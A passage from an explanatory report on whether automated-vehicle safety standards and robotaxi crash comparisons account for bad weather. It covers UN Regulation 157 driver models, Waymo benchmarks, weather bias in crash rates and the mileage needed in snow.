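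The wet road in the main comparison was not very slippery. Its friction coefficient of 0.86 is near the top of Hjelkrem's range for wet roads. The "hard rain" setting has two millimetres of water on the road and a friction coefficient of about 0.001, a fiftieth of Hjelkrem's lowest value for ice. At that friction, a car braking from 50 km/h would slide for almost ten kilometres. The researchers call the setting degenerate, and they have not checked their friction model against measured braking.

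The simulator also calculates friction once, for a speed of 50 km/h, and keeps it constant for the whole drive. On a real road, tyres that have lost contact with the surface in deep water can regain it as the car slows down. In the simulation, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h restores no grip, so the car cannot learn one of the main benefits of slowing down in heavy rain.

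## Using human drivers as the standard for automated vehicles

Companies and regulators use human driving as a standard in two ways. They compare the crash rate of an automated driving system with that of human drivers, or they ask whether the system drives at least as well as a careful and competent person. Neither method yet provides much evidence about snow. The best-known crash comparisons appear to use human crash rates averaged over all weather, and the UN's main model of a careful driver assumes a dry road.

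### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department for Transport, proposes ten principles. It describes a careful and competent driver as better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

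The phrase has no agreed definition. The Department for Transport reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, takes it to mean someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British draft instead describes behaviours, such as recognising bad weather and adjusting the vehicle's driving to "maintain safe margins", but it gives no speeds or gaps for those conditions.

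The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one partly because early British services will be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met it.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h and can hand control back to a driver. Where no more specific rule applies, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. An annex offers two mathematical models of such a driver as optional guidance. They help testers decide which collisions a person could have prevented when a vehicle cuts in, brakes suddenly, or changes lane and reveals something ahead.

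### A driver model for a dry road

The first model brakes in three steps:

- the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk;
- another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts;
- braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

The regulation gives these braking values for a friction coefficient of 1.0, the top of Hjelkrem's range for dry roads. A car cannot brake at 0.774 g on any snow-covered road in Hjelkrem's ranges, or on many of the wet ones.

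The next table shows how far a driver with these reaction times would travel before stopping. For wet roads and snow, it uses the middle of Hjelkrem's ranges and assumes that braking builds up at the same rate until the tyres reach their limit.

| Road | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's assumption, µ = 1.0 | 60 km/h | 42 m |
| Wet, µ = 0.65 | 60 km/h | 45 m |
| Snow, µ = 0.225 | 60 km/h | 84 m |
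| Snow, µ = 0.225 | 40 km/h | 42 m |

Suppose the vehicle ahead changes lane on a snowy road and reveals a stationary car 45 metres away. If a tester assumes a speed of 60 km/h and keeps the regulation's friction value, the collision counts as preventable, even though no driver could stop in time on the snow. If the tester lowers the friction but keeps the speed, the collision counts as unpreventable. But a careful driver might already have slowed to 40 km/h, and could then have stopped.

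The model describes what a driver does once danger appears, while the tester chooses the initial speed and following distance. The model therefore leaves out people's main response to snow, which is to slow down beforehand. The regulation lets testers add friction, weather and lighting to a scenario but gives no values for them.

Other parts of the regulation require the system to adapt its speed to bad weather and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it chooses for the current conditions. The stopping requirement is stricter than ordinary human practice, because the average SHRP2 driver in near fog was probably going too fast to stop in time. The minimum time gap, however, depends only on speed, not on weather. For cars it rises from 1.0 seconds at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, and above that speed national rules apply.

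The regulation also lists bad weather among the events that should make the system ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a stopping manoeuvre. At 100 km/h it would cover 278 metres in that time, although it may slow down. The system must therefore be able to drive for a while in the weather that triggered the request.

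Even on a dry road, it is uncertain how well the models represent a careful driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) applied both models to 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another vehicle cut in. The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. It braked earlier in seven and did not respond in four. The second model, which can brake gently as risk builds, reacted earlier than the driver in 28 cases and later in ten, and never crashed.

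Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not as competent as it should be and the second is too careful. The comparison puts the first model at some disadvantage, because nearly all the events in the original search were near-crashes, in which the human driver had by definition avoided a crash. But those drivers were ordinary volunteers, and a model of a careful driver should be able to avoid the same crashes. The researchers also note that the regulation gives no sources for the first model's values.

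### Weather in the newer UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country decides how to adopt. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth object, it becomes binding on those that accept it.

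In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley reports that a draft of the first text requires manufacturers to describe the weather, lighting, roads and speeds for which a system is designed. They must then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk under those conditions. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements, such as a minimum gap in rain or a friction value for a braking test.

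The second text still sets its general level of safety at that of a competent and careful driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls this driver a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, using driver models, lists of behaviours or both. They would also have to select and interpret any data on human drivers properly.

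This approach avoids applying a dry-road model to snow, but it leaves much to the manufacturer and the approval authority. A company could compare its cars with people driving in snow or exclude snow from the operational design domain. Monitoring after approval may eventually help more than the first safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the rules rely more on such monitoring and on how companies manage safety than on strict tests. The monitoring data will be useful for this purpose only if companies record the weather along with the distance driven.

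### Robotaxi crash rates and their human benchmarks

Almost all the published crash comparisons concern Waymo. The table lists three of the largest, which together show much lower crash rates for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers.

| Distance without a human driver | Outcome | Reduction compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million km | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 11.4 million km | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
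| 40.7 million km | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 40.7 million km | Insurance claims for injury | 92% |
| 91.2 million km | Crashes with serious injury | 85% |

Kusano and colleagues (2024) made the first comparison, using human crash rates from earlier research. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains that the researchers corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The insurance researchers first used a benchmark adjusted to the postal districts where the cars drove. They later added a second benchmark for newer cars with driver-assistance technology, and Waymo's reductions against it were still 86 and 90 percent.

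In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the crash comparison to the 91.2 million kilometres in the last row and broke it down into eleven crash types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The Department for Transport cites the results as evidence that these cars do better than an average driver, but notes that they come from one American operator. Waymo carried out the crash research itself and supplied the data for the insurance study.

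These summaries of the benchmarks contain no mention of matching for weather, so the human rates are probably averages over all conditions. Matching by place ensures that both groups face the same climate, but they may not drive in the same storms, because a robotaxi company can suspend its service while people keep driving and their crashes count in the benchmark.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This comparison would be hard to interpret for weather, because a fleet could have no snow crashes either by driving perfectly in snow or by staying parked.

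### How much weather distorts the total

Suppose people drive a share p of their distance in bad weather, where they crash r times as often per kilometre as in fair weather. Their average crash rate is then

1 + p(r − 1)

times their fair-weather rate. With p = 0.10 and r = 1.7, chosen for illustration, the average is 7 percent higher. A robotaxi that drove only in fair weather, and did so exactly as safely as people, would appear 6.5 percent safer than them.

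The true bias may be a little smaller. The values in the example imply that bad weather accounts for 16 percent of crashes, but the federal figure given at the start is about 12 percent of American crashes. Keeping r at 1.7 and lowering p to match the federal figure gives a bias of about 5 percent.

An error of this size hardly affects the published results. Correcting the benchmark by 7 percent would lower an 80 percent reduction to 79 percent. Even if people drove a quarter of their distance in weather that tripled their crash rate, the corrected reduction would be 70 percent.

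Robotaxis do drive in some bad weather, which makes the bias smaller. If they drive a share q of their distance in it, the benchmark is off by a factor of

[1 + p(r − 1)] / [1 + q(r − 1)]

With q = 0.05 in the first example, the benchmark is about 3 percent too high. If people order more taxis when it rains, q could exceed p, which would make the comparison unfair to the robotaxis.

Even when the bias in the total is small, the cars may be unsafe in some kinds of weather. Suppose a fleet drives 1 percent of its distance in snow, and its crash rate is a fifth of the human rate in fair weather but twice the human rate in snow. If people crash 1.9 times as often in snow as in fair weather, as the Edmonton study found for damage-only collisions, the fleet's total crash rate would still be 77 percent below theirs, and nobody could detect the problem in snow from that total.

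### How many kilometres in snow would be enough?

To support a claim about snow, a company needs results from snow. The simplest case is a fleet that has driven n kilometres in snow without a crash. If its true crash rate is λ per kilometre, and crashes happen independently, the probability of having none is

e^(−λn)

If a fleet's true crash rate is λ, the probability that it drives a distance n without a crash is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. If the fleet has no crashes over that distance, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that it crashes less often than human drivers, the fleet must drive without a crash for a distance of at least 3 divided by the human crash rate.

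*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives American averages of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. These averages cover all weather, so the table also shows them raised for bad weather, with the crash rate multiplied by 1.9 (Edmonton's figure for crashes in snow) and the death rate by 1.34 (the NCICS estimate for fatal crashes in rain or snow).

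| Event to rule out | Assumed human rate | Distance needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, all-weather rate | 1.3 per million km | 2.3 million km |
| Police-reported crash, raised for snow | 2.5 per million km | 1.2 million km |
| Death, all-weather rate | 0.8 per 100 million km | 360 million km |
| Death, raised for precipitation | 1.1 per 100 million km | 270 million km |

The required distance falls as the human crash rate rises, because it is easier to do better than people where they crash often. If snow makes up 1 percent of a fleet's driving, the fleet must drive 120 million kilometres in total to cover 1.2 million in snow. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven about 275 million kilometres without a human driver in four metropolitan areas, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The insurance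 study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, so the fleet's record provides little of the evidence needed for snow.

A fleet whose true crash rate in snow is a fifth of the human rate can also fail this test by bad luck, because it has a 45 percent chance of at least one crash in those 1.2 million kilometres. After one crash, the company would need about 1.9 million kilometres in all to support the same claim.

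These are minimum distances, because kilometres driven in one storm are not fully independent and a major software update may make older results less relevant. A million kilometres on ploughed streets in light flurries would also be little evidence of how well a vehicle drives in a blizzard. The distances needed to measure death rates are so large that companies will have to rely mainly on less serious crashes, simulations and track tests.

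### What studies of human drivers can supply

Test scenarios need starting speeds and gaps, and the studies described earlier provide some. For a motorway in snow, a tester could start with the average SHRP2 speed of 88 km/h and vary it by the standard deviation of 22 km/h. The average time gap in medium to heavy snow, 2.24 seconds, could be the starting gap for the cars around the automated one. That average comes from very few trips, so the tester should try a wide range of gaps. Friction values would have to come from another source.

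Simulations also need other drivers who behave realistically. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, among simulated vehicles meant to behave like ordinary traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the automated vehicle crashed roughly once every 390 kilometres, about 2,000 times as often as the average human driver. The researchers gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so poor visibility could not have caused the crashes. A similar test for snow would need surrounding drivers who slow down and leave larger gaps as people do, and a human crash rate in snow for comparison.

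Zhu and colleagues cite the Beijing, SHRP2 and Florida studies as reasons to include weather in simulations. But in their experiments one neural network controls every car, so the traffic does not reproduce the human behavior those studies found. Friction is also the same throughout each simulated scene, so a car cannot come across a patch of ice, one of the situations most likely to surprise a careful driver.

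The drivers behind an automated car also matter. Regulation 157 lets a system change lanes in front of an approaching vehicle if that vehicle would have to brake at no more than 3.0 m/s². On snow with µ = 0.225, that vehicle's tyres can provide only 2.2 m/s². The numerical limit could therefore allow a lane change that requires the approaching vehicle to brake harder than it can, although the regulation also forbids lane changes that create an unreasonable risk, which should rule this out.

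Speed studies can also show when caution creates a hazard. An automated car in fog with 61 metres of visibility must keep to about 74 km/h to stop for an obstacle, by the earlier calculation. A human driver approaching from behind at the average SHRP2 speed in near fog would need only about 14 metres to match that speed, including the distance covered while reacting. Slowing to a safe speed therefore seems manageable for an attentive driver behind, unlike stopping in the lane.

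### Should automated vehicles drive like people?

The strongest reason for automated vehicles not to copy human drivers in bad weather is that people often follow other vehicles too closely, as in the Dutch fog experiment, or drive too fast, as in the SHRP2 recordings of snow. Copying them would preserve much of the extra risk of bad weather.

People's reasons for driving as they do in bad weather may not apply to a machine. Drivers in fog stay close to the car ahead partly because they use it as a guide for steering. A car with radar and a detailed map may be able to track that vehicle and find the lane from much further back. In other conditions, the machine may need to be more careful than a person. For example, a system that relies on cameras may have to slow down when there is dirt on a lens, even if a driver could see clearly through the windscreen.

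The usual reply is that a regulator can require an automated car to be as safe as a careful driver without requiring it to imitate one, for example by keeping the same gap or checking the mirror in the same way. Regulation 157 already uses its human models this way, since automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a person could not. Its rule about stopping for a stationary vehicle likewise specifies the result and lets the system choose its speed.

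That reply is convincing for a standard based on results, but less so for one based on behaviour. The British government argues that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. In thick fog, it is unclear what behaving like such a driver means, because some people keep the car ahead in sight and others drop back until it disappears. Either could be dangerous at the wrong speed. The draft principle about safe margins is more useful here than a description of what drivers usually do, though someone still has to decide how large the margins should be.

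Regulators cannot avoid that decision by waiting for crash rates, since a fleet would have to drive a long way in snow before its crash rate was reliable. Researchers could help by recording how drivers who meet the Dutch definition (good enough to train as examiners) behave in fog and on snow. The Beijing experiment used professional drivers, but their occupation does not show that they drive carefully. The speeds and gaps that better drivers choose would be a more suitable standard for testers than those of the average motorist. Testers would still need to check these choices against measured friction, because even an examiner has to guess how slippery the road is.
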